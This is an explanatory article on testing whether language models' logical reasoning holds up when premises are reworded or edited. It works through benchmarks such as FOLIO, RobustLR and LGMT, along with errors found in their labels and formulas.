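# How robust is logical reasoning in language models? Testing with changed premises and wording, and the limits of fine-tuning on logic datasets

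## What it means for a model to reason robustly

A language model, a program trained on text to produce more text, reasons robustly when it answers a logic problem correctly however the problem is worded, and changes its answer when the logic changes. Ordinary benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems with known answers) don't measure this because they usually include each problem in only one wording. A high score therefore doesn't show whether the model followed the argument or relied on something that merely tends to accompany the right answer. One standard way to test robustness is the deductive reasoning task, in which the model decides whether a conclusion follows from given premises.

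- Dana has a staff permit.
- Anyone who has a staff permit or a visitor's pass may use the garage.
- Everyone who may use the garage has signed the safety form.
- Lee has not signed the safety form.

Conclusion: Dana has signed the safety form.

The bulleted sentences are the premises, which the solver accepts as true even if they are false in reality. Two of them are rules, meaning premises of the form "if this, then that" ("anyone who has a permit may..." means "if someone has a permit, they may..."). The other two are facts about particular people. Dana has a permit, so Dana may use the garage. Everyone who may use the garage has signed, so Dana has signed. The answer is True, and the fact about Lee isn't needed to reach it.

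Reordering the premises leaves the answer True. So does renaming Dana, or replacing the garage with a library and the safety form with a lending agreement, as long as each new word replaces the old one everywhere and no two things end up with the same name. But if the "or" in the garage rule becomes "and", so that only people with both a staff permit and a visitor's pass may use the garage, the conclusion no longer follows. Dana might have a visitor's pass too and have signed the form, or might have no pass and have never seen the form, and both situations fit all four premises.

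By the standard test, premises entail a conclusion if no possible situation makes all the premises true and the conclusion false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* describes this relation as necessary, meaning it allows no exceptions, and formal, meaning it depends on the structure of the sentences rather than their subject. A valid argument therefore stays valid when non-logical words such as "Dana", "permit" and "garage" are consistently replaced, as long as logical words such as "or", "and", "not", "if" and "every" stay the same. The encyclopedia contrasts this with the step from "Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son" to "Peter is Greg's cousin", which nobody would dispute but which depends on the meaning of "cousin". A formal test has to include that meaning as a further premise. *FOLIO* (Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a dataset of English premises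 and conclusions written by experts, includes such premises wherever an argument needs them.

The task has three possible answers. True means that the premises entail the conclusion. False means that they entail its opposite. For example, "Lee may use the garage" is False because it would require Lee to have signed. Uncertain, which some datasets such as FOLIO call Unknown, means that the premises entail neither, as with Dana's signature after the change to "and". Uncertain is as definite an answer as the other two, so answering True because Dana has *probably* signed is a mistake.

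FOLIO's writers also translated each sentence into first-order logic, a formal language in which a computer can check what follows from what. The garage rule becomes

∀x ((Permit(x) ∨ Pass(x)) → Garage(x))

which reads "for every x, if x has a permit or x has a pass, then x may use the garage". The edited rule differs in one symbol, ∧ ("and") in place of ∨ ("or"). The translation also brings out an ambiguity that is easy to miss in English. The symbol ∨ means "one or the other or both", but people often use "or" to mean "one or the other and not both". On that narrower reading the original problem changes its answer to Uncertain, because Dana might hold both documents and then the rule would not apply. Schoelkopf and colleagues reserved "either... or" for the narrow reading, and added "or both" to the wide one where the difference mattered. Elsewhere they left a plain "or" for the model to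 work out. A tester who leaves the reading open may count a defensible answer as an error.

*RobustLR* (Sanyal, Liao and Ren, 2022), an early benchmark for this kind of robustness, uses the same contrast. Suppose Charlie is tall, and Erin is kind if Charlie is tall or round. Then Erin is kind. If "tall or round" is changed to "tall and round", the answer becomes Uncertain. The benchmark also rewrites rules into equivalent forms. In the garage problem, "everyone who may use the garage has signed" could become "anyone who has not signed may not use the garage", which is worded differently but has the same consequences. A controlled change like these, whose effect on the right answer is known, is called a perturbation. Sanyal and colleagues call a model logically robust if it behaves consistently across both kinds of perturbation.

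Consistency requires more than giving the same answer every time. A model that always answered True would pass every reordering and renaming of Dana's problem, and only the "and" version would reveal the failure. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, distinguish poor performance from performance that looks adequate but turns out to be unstable, and use the term "robustness" only for the second. A model that gets 40% of problems right in every wording needs better reasoning, while one that gets 90% right in the published wording and 60% in another has a robustness problem that its benchmark score doesn't show.

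### Contracts, rules and safety arguments

Outside a benchmark, two insurers can write the same exclusion in different words, and two lawyers can ask about it in different ways. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) measured how much the phrasing of a question affects models' answers. They used 138 scenarios based on real insurance contracts. In one, a policy covers damage to a car's "accessories", and the driver's GPS breaks in an accident. They asked 15 models whether the policy covered the loss in each scenario, phrasing the question in nine ways, including "yes or no", "no or yes", "do you agree that...", a version with "not" added, and a choice between A and B. They converted every reply into a verdict of covered or not covered, so that a "no" to a negated question counted the same as a "yes" to a plain one.

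A consistent model would reach the same verdict across all nine phrasings of a scenario, but this happened in 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. GPT-4 accounted for five of those combinations. At least eight phrasings agreed in about half of its scenarios, which is much better than the other models but less consistent than a policyholder would want. When asked the plain yes-or-no question, six models each gave a single verdict for at least 127 of the 138 scenarios, much like the model that always answers True. Purushothama and colleagues point out that a party to a dispute could keep rephrasing the question until a model gave the answer they wanted.

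The result should carry somewhat less weight for three reasons. One phrasing asked whether the model disagreed that the policyholder was not covered, which is hard for people too, although dropping the four most disruptive phrasings still left only a third of the cases unanimous. Most of the models had little training beyond learning to predict text and follow instructions, and none represents the systems of late 2026. The study also tests interpretation, meaning what ordinary people would take "accessory" to mean, whereas deduction works out what the contract implies once that meaning is fixed.

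Applying a rule usually takes both interpretation and deduction. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of deciding whether an ambulance counts as a vehicle under a park's vehicle ban. It also describes judges who have tried models on such questions, including Kevin Newsom, who used ChatGPT to test the meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained". A model could classify the ambulance correctly and still misapply an ordinance with two conditions and an exception, or it could reason flawlessly from the wrong definition. Tests like Dana's garage isolate the deductive part, which makes their results easier to interpret but limits what a court can learn from them.

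The problem also arises in safety engineering, where an assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system such as a car or an air traffic control centre is acceptably safe. An assurance case can run to more than 500 pages, and the same argument can be written as plain prose, structured prose or a diagram. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models review assurance cases from healthcare, cars and computing. The models found and described some real weaknesses, but they also invented things and wrote comments too generic to be useful, and the researchers concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. They scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. Those scores do not measure whether a reworded argument would get the same verdict, which seems worth knowing because a safety review is meant to catch unsupported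 claims however they are phrased.

A model can also contradict itself across questions. In the garage example, it would do so by answering True to both "Dana has signed" and "Dana has not signed". The proposal for the *Workshop on Logical Reasoning of Large Language Models* at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, describes this as a problem and mentions medical diagnosis and legal reasoning as uses that need precise deduction. The proposal presents the problem as motivation for the workshop but includes no measurement of it.

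### A claim and its missing evidence

An obvious remedy is to fine-tune models on logic problems, which means training existing models further on a dataset of such problems. In the usual, supervised form, each problem is paired with its right answer, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that answer more likely. A model trained on a thousand problems like Dana's will probably get better at similar problems, but it is hard to know how similar they must be. New problems are in-distribution if they come from the same process as the training examples, with the same writers or templates and similar lengths and subjects. Otherwise they are out-of-distribution. For a model trained on garage problems, a garage problem with a new name in place of Dana's would be in-distribution, while the same inference buried in a page of insurance terms would be out-of-distribution.

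In their February 2025 survey, *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Liu, Fu and colleagues report that models fine-tuned on datasets like FOLIO "excel in controlled settings" but struggle with "adversarial perturbations or semantically equivalent rephrasings". (An adversarial perturbation is a change chosen because it is likely to make the model fail.) They attribute this inconsistency to reliance on surface-level statistical correlations and limited out-of-distribution generalisation, which is a plausible explanation.

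But that passage describes no experiment of its own and cites only the paper that introduced FOLIO, which does not support the survey's claim. Schoelkopf and colleagues fine-tuned five models, all tiny by present standards, on 1,001 FOLIO problems and tested them on 226 others. The models got between 56.8% and 65.9% right, compared with 38.5% for always picking the most common label and 95.98% for experts. The models learned something, but it would be odd to say they excelled, even on in-distribution problems, and in Song and colleagues' terms this looks like simply poor performance.

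The paper's one relevant perturbation test, by contrast, gives some evidence of stability. When Schoelkopf and colleagues shuffled the premises, accuracy moved up or down by roughly 1% in most settings, or about two problems out of 226. They ran the test to check whether premise order in FOLIO gave away the answer, and concluded that it did not. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model could switch from right to wrong on twenty problems and from wrong to right on twenty others without changing its total score. The researchers did not reword the problems or replace "or" with "and".

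The FOLIO paper's closest evidence about the cause is a review of GPT-4's wrong answers, about 5% of which used common sense as a shortcut. However, GPT-4 had not been fine-tuned on FOLIO, and far more of its errors, about 65%, came from failing to build a long chain of reasoning.

The survey also lists FOLIO as a dataset with two labels, True and False, when it has a third, Uncertain. This error matters because the change from "or" to "and" produces the Uncertain label. Elsewhere in the survey, Liu and colleagues cite experiments on sensitivity to syntax and on out-of-distribution tasks, but they do not connect them to models fine-tuned on FOLIO. The claim could still be true, but it remains a hypothesis, and it combines several claims that could be true or false separately.

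### Three questions

To measure whether accuracy falls when a problem changes, researchers can test a fine-tuned model on the original and changed problems and compare the results. The comparison requires the correct answer to every changed problem. It must also separate the two kinds of change, because a model may handle shuffled premises well but a swapped connective badly.

A drop in accuracy alone doesn't show why a model failed. Suppose a model answers True to both versions of Dana's problem. It may have learned that a conclusion which shares many words with the premises is usually True, which is the sort of surface correlation Liu and colleagues have in mind. But it may also have misunderstood the word "and", or relied on what it has learned about real garages, where one document is usually enough. Liu and colleagues contrast surface correlations with "causal relationships". Since a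 premise does not cause a conclusion, they presumably mean the features of a problem that determine its answer. To show that a model relies on some other feature, an experimenter has to vary that feature while keeping the logic fixed and check whether the answers change.

Training that restores a model's accuracy on perturbed problems may not carry over to new domains. Liu and colleagues ask whether models can become robust without losing their ability to adapt across domains. The common remedy is to add perturbed problems to the training data, which Song and colleagues describe as effective but expensive, and limited in domain. A model trained on many pairs like the two garage problems could also learn that a rule containing "and" signals Uncertain, instead of learning what "and" means. It would score perfectly on such pairs, but it would answer incorrectly if we added the premise that Dana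 also has a visitor's pass, which makes the right answer True again.

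## Choosing test problems and checking their answers

A robustness test depends on the quality of its original problems, because the answer to each changed problem is either copied from the original or recalculated from it. The published answers have to be right, and a model should not be able to reach them without following the argument. FOLIO is an obvious place to start because each English sentence comes with a logical formula, so a computer can work out the new answer after an edit.

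### Where FOLIO's problems come from

Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues spent 980 hours creating FOLIO, a dataset of 487 stories, each a set of premises with several conclusions to judge. They assigned 1,001 conclusions to training, 203 to validation (checking a model during development) and 226 to the final test. They kept all of a story's conclusions in the same part, so no test story appears in the training data.

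For 304 of the stories, called WikiLogic, the writers opened random Wikipedia pages in search of a topic and then wrote everything from scratch. One story is about turkeys. With shortened names, its premises and formulas are:

| English | Formula |
|---|---|
| There are six types of wild turkey: Eastern, Osceola, Gould's, Merriam's, Rio Grande and Ocellated. | ∀x (WildTurkey(x) → (Eastern(x) ∨ Osceola(x) ∨ Goulds(x) ∨ Merriams(x) ∨ RioGrande(x) ∨ Ocellated(x))) |
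| Tom is a wild turkey. | WildTurkey(tom) |
| Tom is not Eastern, not Osceola and not Gould's (three premises). | ¬Eastern(tom); ¬Osceola(tom); ¬Goulds(tom) |
| Tom is neither Merriam's nor Rio Grande. | ¬Merriams(tom) ∧ ¬RioGrande(tom) |

The symbol ¬ means "not". "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey" is True by elimination, and "Tom is an Eastern wild turkey" is False. "Joey is a wild turkey" is Uncertain because no premise mentions Joey.

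The other 183 stories, called HybLogic, began as templates. The researchers chained together syllogisms (two-premise arguments such as "all M are P, all S are M, so all S are P") and added "and", "or" and "if". Writers then replaced the letters with phrases about, say, employees and promotions. Most WikiLogic conclusions depend on one to five premises, and most HybLogic conclusions on five to eight.

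Finally, the researchers ran the formulas through an inference engine, a program that computes whether a conclusion follows, and compared the results with the labels. This check can reveal a label that conflicts with the formulas, but human reviewers had to judge whether each formula meant the same as its English sentence.

Results on the two parts were an early reason for caution about fine-tuning. RoBERTa-large, a small model from 2019 fine-tuned on FOLIO, scored 60.7% on WikiLogic and 63.5% on HybLogic, the template part. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had only a few examples in the prompt, did much worse on HybLogic, with GPT-3.5 falling from 68.9% to 47.7% and GPT-4 from 75.4% to 53.1%. Han and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa had learned some of the templates' logical patterns. That seems plausible, because a model can still learn a template from training stories when the test stories are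 held out.

RoBERTa scored slightly higher on HybLogic than on WikiLogic, but the difference is only about three problems if the two parts make up similar shares of the test. The more interesting result is that its score didn't drop. The GPT models' scores did, and by far too much to dismiss as a difference of a few problems. The cause could be HybLogic's longer arguments, or WikiLogic's resemblance to text the models had already seen. Difficulty understanding the sentences is less likely, because GPT-4 did better on HybLogic (67.9%) than on WikiLogic (59.1%) when it only had to translate the problems and the engine did the deduction. Nobody tested the explanation for RoBERTa's result by holding out whole templates, which would be the natural next experiment.

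### Wrong formulas and wrong labels

Suppose an annotator had translated "Lee has not signed the safety form" in the garage problem as Signed(lee), dropping the "not". The answer about Dana would still be True because the argument never uses that premise, so an inference engine would not detect the error. A tester then changes the conclusion to "Lee may use the garage". In English the answer is False, but the engine computes Uncertain from the faulty formula. A model that correctly answers False is marked wrong, and the change to the problem appears to have caused the failure.

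If a problem has the wrong label and the tester only shuffles its premises, a model that reasons correctly loses a point on both versions, so the error doesn't affect the difference between its scores. But a model that had memorised the wrong label, and then reasoned correctly about a reworded version, would seem to have got worse.

FOLIO has both kinds of error. In *LINC*, Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023) used a language model to translate problems into formulas and a theorem prover to decide the answers. While preparing the data, they found faults in 22 of 204 validation examples and dropped them. Four of the 22 had unbalanced parentheses, eight had labels that didn't match the formulas, and ten had a different number of formulas than premises.

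Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, examined 302 training sentences that two models had apparently mistranslated on every attempt. In 93 of them the fault lay in FOLIO's own formula. One was "Some musicians love music", which FOLIO renders as

∃x (Musician(x) → Love(x, music))

or "there is something that, if it is a musician, loves music". A chair makes that true, since a chair is not a musician. The formula needs ∧ in place of →. The 93 errors are about 6% of the sentences in the study, but this is a minimum, because the researchers looked only where both models disagreed with the dataset.

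In June 2026 the same group published a full review of the validation part in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026). Two reviewers with training in logic each examined half of the formulas and then checked the other's half. They disagreed about correctness in 9.1% of cases and settled these by discussion. Of 275 items, 117 (42.5%) had a wrong formula. In 29 of these the formula was malformed, for example with a missing parenthesis or "Studen" for "Student". The other 88 formulas were well formed but had the wrong meaning.

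The reviewers also read 100 items from MALLS, a collection of about 28,000 sentences and formulas that GPT-4 generated, and found 42 wrong. One sentence states that a vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities. Its formula reverses the condition, so every relaxing vacation must include both.

The 42.5% is the share of items that are wrong, and an item can contain several sentences. Of the 275 FOLIO items, 202 are single conclusions. The other 73 are whole sets of premises, averaging about six sentences, and one wrong sentence makes the whole set count as wrong. If each wrong item contained just one wrong sentence, about 18% of the sentences would be wrong.

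The labels were much more accurate, and the reviewers corrected 17 of the 202 (8.4%). When they ran the Z3 solver on the original formulas, the result differed from the published label 18% of the time, mostly because the formulas were wrong. In about 2% of cases, the cause was unstated background knowledge. In an example from Olausson and colleagues, people who read books gain knowledge and become smarter, and Harry has read *Walden*. FOLIO labels "Harry is smarter than before" True, but the premises don't include that Harry is a person, so the answer under a strict translation is Uncertain.

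Label errors matter if a tester only rewords the English and keeps the published labels. A perfect reasoner would then score 91.6% on the uncorrected validation set. If a solver computes new labels after an edit, errors in the formulas matter too.

Brunello and colleagues also measured how the corrections affected translation scores. They gave three models each English text and a list of permitted predicates and names, and counted an answer as right if it was logically equivalent to the reference formula. On FOLIO, accuracy rose from 50.9% to 74.2% for Gemma 4 31B, from 48.4% to 61.5% for GPT-4o-mini and from 47.5% to 58.5% for Qwen3-30B. Correct translations had been marked wrong because the references were incorrect, and this had hidden most of Gemma's lead. Some of the gain may also come from corrections to the list of predicates and names, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.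 The gains don't show better deduction, since the experiment tested only translation.

Ambiguity also affects 17.8% of the FOLIO items and 51% of the MALLS items. FOLIO's writers meant "either... or" to exclude "both", but Olausson and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the formulas. The formula for "An animal is either a rabbit or a squirrel" uses the inclusive ∨, while the one for "a man is either kind or evil" uses the exclusive reading. These sentences therefore need individual checks before anyone swaps "or" for "and".

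### Answers that don't need the argument

A correctly labelled problem can still be a poor test if its answer is easy to guess. To check for this, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed the premises from several datasets and asked GPT-4 to answer from prior knowledge alone. In their own dataset, *JustLogic*, a program builds each argument and fills it with randomly chosen factual sentences, so the premises are often absurd.

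| Dataset | Origin | Distinct words | GPT-4 without premises | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | Experts | 4,351 | 40.0% | 33.3% |
| LogiQA 2.0 | Chinese civil service exam | 10,004 | 52.1% | 25.0% |
| ProofWriter | Program with fixed templates | 101 | 37.0% | 33.3% |
| JustLogic | Program with real-world sentences | 10,557 | 33.7% | 33.3% |

The LogiQA result shows a serious flaw in a logic test. FOLIO's result is much less serious than it looks, because always giving the most common answer already scores 38.5% on its test set. Still, some FOLIO answers can be guessed from the conclusion alone, such as one about which country won the most medals at the last summer Olympics.

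JustLogic has a worse shortcut, even though it looks nearly perfect in this comparison. When the right answer is True or False, the conclusion or its opposite always appears in the argument. When the answer is Uncertain, the program took the conclusion from elsewhere. Chen and colleagues report that a rule using this pattern and a difference in phrasing scores 79.6% without any reasoning, higher than seven of the ten models they tested and the human average of 73.0%. Removing the premises can't reveal this shortcut, because it depends on the overlap between premises and conclusion. FOLIO's question about Joey has the same weakness on a small scale.

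In *DivLogicEval*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025) told GPT-3.5 to answer as well as it could "without performing any logical reasoning". Its accuracy rose from 57.3% to 59.8% on ReClor, which draws on the GMAT and LSAT admission tests, and from 51.9% to 53.2% on LogiQA 2.0. On their own dataset, also called DivLogicEval, it fell from 32.2% to 28.6%, where random guessing would score 25%.

These numbers are weak evidence. An instruction can't switch off a model's reasoning, GPT-3.5 is an old model, and changes of one to four points are close to ordinary variation. In the same study, another model's accuracy ranged from 30.0% to 32.4% over five identical runs. But the result is consistent with the LogiQA figure in the table, and together they suggest that a good score on exam questions can depend heavily on general knowledge.

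### Experts, exams and programs

Exam questions are useful for testing whether a model can handle realistic text that mixes logic with common sense. They are poorly suited to controlled changes because they come without logical formulas, so a person has to work out the new answer after every edit. A drop in accuracy could also mean that the edit removed a familiar cue, not that the model failed to follow the argument.

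FOLIO has natural sentences, reasoning with "all" and "some", and formulas to compute with. It is also small, with only 202 conclusions in its validation set, so one wrong label changes the score by about half a percentage point. That matters when the effect under study is only a few points.

Programs can generate as many problems as a tester wants, at a chosen length, with a known answer to each and no risk that the model has memorised them. But a flaw in the program can affect thousands of problems at once, as happened with JustLogic. The range of logic is also often narrow, and neither JustLogic nor DivLogicEval tests reasoning with "all" and "some". Generated English can also make the problems harder. To build DivLogicEval, Chung and colleagues generated logical formulas, checked the answers with a solver, and replaced the letters with unrelated everyday sentences. GPT-4 got 32.2% of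 the resulting problems right, and 39.1% when given them as bare symbols, so the bizarre sentences probably caused some of its errors in English.

It makes sense to use both FOLIO and a generated set. A drop in accuracy only on FOLIO may be due to the labels or background knowledge, while a drop only on the generated problems may be due to their odd prose.

### Before changing anything

1. Record which release of the dataset you use. FOLIO's validation part has 203 conclusions in the original paper, 204 in the file that Olausson and colleagues used and 202 in the version that Brunello and colleagues corrected. The corrected version is the best starting point.
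2. Run a solver on every problem, asking whether the conclusion follows and whether its opposite does, and compare the result with the label. If both follow, the premises contradict one another and the problem is useless.
3. Have two people compare every formula with its sentence, including premises that the original answer doesn't need.
4. Rewrite or set aside ambiguous sentences, and add any missing background knowledge as a premise.
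5. Test the model on the conclusions alone, and score some crude rules, such as answering Uncertain whenever a conclusion contains a name that the premises lack. Compare the results with always giving the most common answer, since random guessing is too low a bar.
6. If you plan to fine-tune on template-based problems, keep some templates entirely out of training.

The third check takes the most time, but a model can help by picking which formulas to review first. Brunello and colleagues used Gemma to check each formula and put the suspicious ones at the front. In a simulation with a reviewer who fixed every error they read, 90% of the FOLIO items were correct after the reviewer had read about 20% of them, compared with 76% when reading in random order. This could make it practical to correct FOLIO's much larger training set, which the 2026 audit did not cover. Keeping only the formulas that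 Gemma accepted would be even faster, and more than 97% of those were correct, but it would discard about half of the data and probably many of the hardest problems.

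## Changing a problem while knowing its right answer

To score a model on a changed problem, a tester has to know the new problem's right answer. Some changes, such as shuffling the premises, don't affect the answer. After any other change, the tester has to work it out again. A change that affects the answer can look almost identical in English to one that doesn't, and a tester who confuses them will count the model's correct answer as a mistake.

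The garage problem shows how this happens. In it, Dana has a staff permit, anyone with a permit or a visitor's pass may use the garage, everyone who may use it has signed the safety form, and Lee has not signed. The conclusion that Dana has signed is True.

### Changes that keep the answer

| Change | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the premises | The sentence about Lee comes first | True |
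| Duplicate a premise | "Dana has a staff permit" appears twice | True |
| Rename a person | Priya replaces Dana everywhere | True |
| Use converse phrasing | "A staff permit belongs to Dana" | True |
| Use the contrapositive | "Anyone who has not signed the safety form may not use the garage" | True |
| Split or merge rules | "Anyone with a staff permit may use the garage" and "Anyone with a visitor's pass may use the garage" replace the rule containing "or" | True |
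| Add an irrelevant sentence | "All dresses are clothes" | True |
| Paraphrase | "Holders of a staff permit or a visitor's pass are allowed to use the garage" | True |

Reordering the premises doesn't change the right answer as long as no sentence depends on an earlier one through a word like "she" or "this". A replacement name must not already appear in the problem. If Lee replaced Dana, the premises would imply that Lee has signed the form and also state that Lee has not.

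Paraphrases are riskier because one that looks fair can still change the answer. Rewording the third premise as "Everyone who uses the garage has signed the safety form" makes the answer Uncertain, since Dana may be allowed to use the garage but never do so. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which "my car has four wheels" supports the conclusion "I own a car". Replacing "car" with "vehicle" in the premise alone breaks the argument, because a vehicle with four wheels need not be a car.

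The contrapositive of "if p then q" is "if not q then not p". Reversing the rule without adding the negations gives "everyone who has signed the safety form may use the garage", which makes Dana's answer Uncertain. Rules containing "or" are even harder to convert. The contrapositive of the garage rule is "anyone who may not use the garage has neither a permit nor a pass". If a tester writes "lacks a permit or lacks a pass", the sentence is equivalent to the rule requiring both documents. Dana could then be barred for lacking a pass, so the answer is again Uncertain. "Does not have a permit or a pass" is worse, because readers can take the "not" to cover both documents or only the first.

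Sanyal and colleagues use the contrapositive and two distributive laws to make the equivalent versions in RobustLR, with 20,000 test problems for each. One distributive law merges two rules with the same result. "If p then q" and "if r then q" become "if p or r then q", which reverses the split in the garage table. Joining the conditions with "and" would make the merged rule stricter. The other law merges rules with the same condition. "Everyone who may use the garage has signed the form" and "everyone who may use the garage has a locker" become "everyone who may use the garage has signed the form and has a locker".

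In these laws, "or" is inclusive. If "or" is read as exclusive, the answer to Dana's original problem is Uncertain, and splitting the rule in two changes it to True, because a permit is then enough whatever else Dana holds. A model that reads "or" as exclusive would therefore be right to change its answer.

Converse phrasing matters most for relations with a direction. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, generate lines of 4 to 1,024 people, state who is in front in each pair of neighbours, and ask about the two people at the ends. The second version of each problem rewords some premises, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy", and also reorders the premises and the list of names. To separate these two changes, they also make control versions that change only the order. Another test uses negation. "Amy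 is not behind Bob" implies that Amy is in front only if nobody can stand side by side, so the problem has to state that the order is strict.

### Deriving the changes from formulas

Zhou and colleagues try to avoid bad paraphrases by changing the formula first and the English second. Their method, logic-grounded metamorphic testing (LGMT), adapts metamorphic testing from software engineering, which checks whether a program's outputs on related inputs agree as they should. It can reveal an inconsistency even when nobody knows the right answer. LGMT has 20 types of change at four levels:

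- Ten types rewrite a formula, for example by turning "if p then q" into "not p, or q".
- Two types replace names or properties with new symbols, so that the garage rule might become "anything with property P or property Q has property R".
- Five types rearrange the premises by reordering them, duplicating one, adding an irrelevant one, joining two with "and", or splitting such a pair.
- Three types alter the conclusion, for example to "it is not the case that Dana has not signed" or "Dana has signed, or five times five equals one".

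A program applies the change, and a language model then translates only the altered formulas back into English, with instructions not to simplify or reason. The other sentences keep their original wording. Zhou and colleagues applied the method to the datasets FOLIO, LogicNLI and ProverQA. They obtained 76,298 pairs of original and changed problems and sampled up to 200 for each type, for a total of 3,091.

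Equivalent formulas don't guarantee equivalent English sentences. *LGMT* (Zhou, Fang and Zheng, 2026), a later paper about the software, reports that 2,673 of the 3,091 pairs come from FOLIO. The original study removed only the FOLIO problems whose formulas a program couldn't parse, but many FOLIO formulas don't match their sentences. For example, the formula for "some musicians love music" has "if" where it needs "and". LGMT's first rewriting rule would correctly turn this formula into "there is something that is not a musician or loves music". That sentence doesn't mean the same as the original, even though the formulas are equivalent, and the model under test is given only the English.

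Zhou and colleagues checked for false alarms by sampling 360 of the 4,613 cases in which a model had given two different answers, and asking GPT-5.4 whether the new English matched the new formula. It flagged 54 cases. People reviewed those and found four bad translations and one misread answer, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 1.4%. That is probably too low, because nobody reviewed the other 306 by hand. The comparison also couldn't detect errors in the original formula, as in the musicians example. A tester could reduce this problem by running LGMT on the corrected FOLIO validation set.

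A correct translation can also be ambiguous. One example in the study starts from "all social media applications have chat features or video features". In the rewritten version, every application either isn't social media or has chat or video features. If "either... or" excludes "both", as FOLIO's writers intended, an application that isn't social media can't have chat features. The original sentence allows it to. Adding "or five times five equals one" to a True conclusion keeps it True. But if "Lee may use the garage" is False, "Lee may use the garage, or five times five equals one" is False only if the solver may use arithmetic, which the premises don't mention.

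### Edits that change the answer

RobustLR's conjunction scheme adds a condition to a rule and then varies the facts. Let p stand for "Dana has a staff permit", t for "Dana has a visitor's pass" and q for "Dana may use the garage". The model has to judge q.

| Rule | Stated facts | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| If p then q | p | True |
| If p and t then q | p | Uncertain |
| If p and t then q | p, t | True |
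| If p and t then q | p, not t | Uncertain |
| If p and t then not q | p | Uncertain |
| If p and t then not q | p, t | False |
| If p and t then not q | p, not t | Uncertain |

The answer in the fourth row is not False, because the rule covers only people who have both documents. Someone without a pass might be allowed in for another reason, such as working as a guard. For the answer to be False, the rule would have to allow in *only* people with both.

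Four of the seven answers are Uncertain, so a model that always answered Uncertain would get more than half of these problems right. Sanyal and colleagues also built schemes for "or" and "not". When the rule is "if p or t then q" and the problem states p, the answer is still True, so an added condition doesn't always change the answer. The rule "if p then not q" makes the answer False, while "if not p then q" makes it Uncertain because the rule no longer applies to Dana.

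The edited rule must be part of the proof of the conclusion, and t must not already appear in the problem. Even then, the edit fails if the conclusion can be proved another way. For example, if the garage problem also said that everyone with a staff permit signs the safety form on their first day, changing "or" to "and" would leave Dana's answer True.

Knights and Knaves puzzles can be edited in similar ways without needing an Uncertain answer. Each inhabitant of an island is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver must work out who is which. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) generated puzzles with two to eight people. In one, Oliver says, "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave." Jacob says, "Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight."

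If Oliver were a knave, Jacob's statement would amount to "Jacob is a knave", which neither a truth-teller nor a liar can say about himself. So Oliver is a knight, and since Oliver tells the truth, Jacob is a knave. The researchers then changed the puzzle in two ways:

- A leaf change replaces one basic claim inside a statement. If Oliver says "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knight", both are knights.
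- A statement change replaces everything one person says. If Oliver says "If Oliver is a knight then Jacob is a knight", both are again knights.

A program finds the new answer by trying every combination of knights and knaves, four for two people and 256 for eight. It accepts an edit only if exactly one combination works and that combination differs from the original solution, and it stops after 2,000 attempts. It always succeeded for statement changes. For leaf changes, it succeeded on all the training puzzles with seven or eight people but on only 76% of those with two. The puzzles where it failed may differ from the rest, so it would be fairer to compare scores on leaf-changed puzzles only with scores on the originals they came from.

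Xie and colleagues also changed only the wording. They shuffled the statements, used uncommon names such as Zephyr and Isolde, or called the two groups saints and sinners. In another version, they swapped the definitions, so that knaves tell the truth and knights lie. The same people are truthful as before, but they are now labeled knaves in the answer key. The logic is no harder, but the solver has to ignore the usual meaning of "knave".

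### Premises that contradict common knowledge

With a counterfactual premise, the solver must also set aside what it knows. One way to create such premises is to replace nouns throughout a problem, which can make the sentences absurd but leaves the argument unchanged. For example, if "the moon" replaces "the safety form", everyone who may use the garage has signed the moon, Lee has not, and "Dana has signed the moon" is True.

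Wu and colleagues (2024) made swaps of this kind by hand in 81 FOLIO problems, keeping the published answers. Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025), in *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, reused the set and found that it is simpler than FOLIO as a whole. Its problems average 4.3 premises, compared with 5.3 in the full validation set, and all five models scored higher on the 81 originals when asked for a direct answer. A score on this set therefore shouldn't be treated as a score on FOLIO as a whole.

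Swaps can also remove background knowledge that an argument needs. FOLIO's problem about Harry and *Walden* relies on Harry being a person, which no premise states. If a teapot replaced Harry, a rule about people who read books would no longer clearly apply, so keeping the label True would be a mistake.

The other approach is to negate a premise, which usually changes the answer. Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025) did this in *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, using problems from LogicBench. GPT-3.5 wrote these problems to illustrate standard inference rules, and people checked them. Hoppe and colleagues used 520 yes-or-no questions about 180 short texts, covering nine rules. They made 160 counterfactual problems covering eight of those rules by inserting negations by hand and reversing each answer.

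Suppose that all men are mortal and Socrates is a man. The conclusion "Socrates is mortal" is True, but there are several ways to negate the first premise:

| New premise | Answer |
|---|---|
| No men are mortal | False |
| Not all men are mortal | Uncertain |
| All men are not mortal | Depends on the reading |

Hoppe and colleagues use the unambiguous premise "all men are immortal", which makes the conclusion "Socrates is mortal" False. "Not all men are mortal" means only that at least one man is immortal, and that man might not be Socrates. "All men are not mortal" can mean the same as either one.

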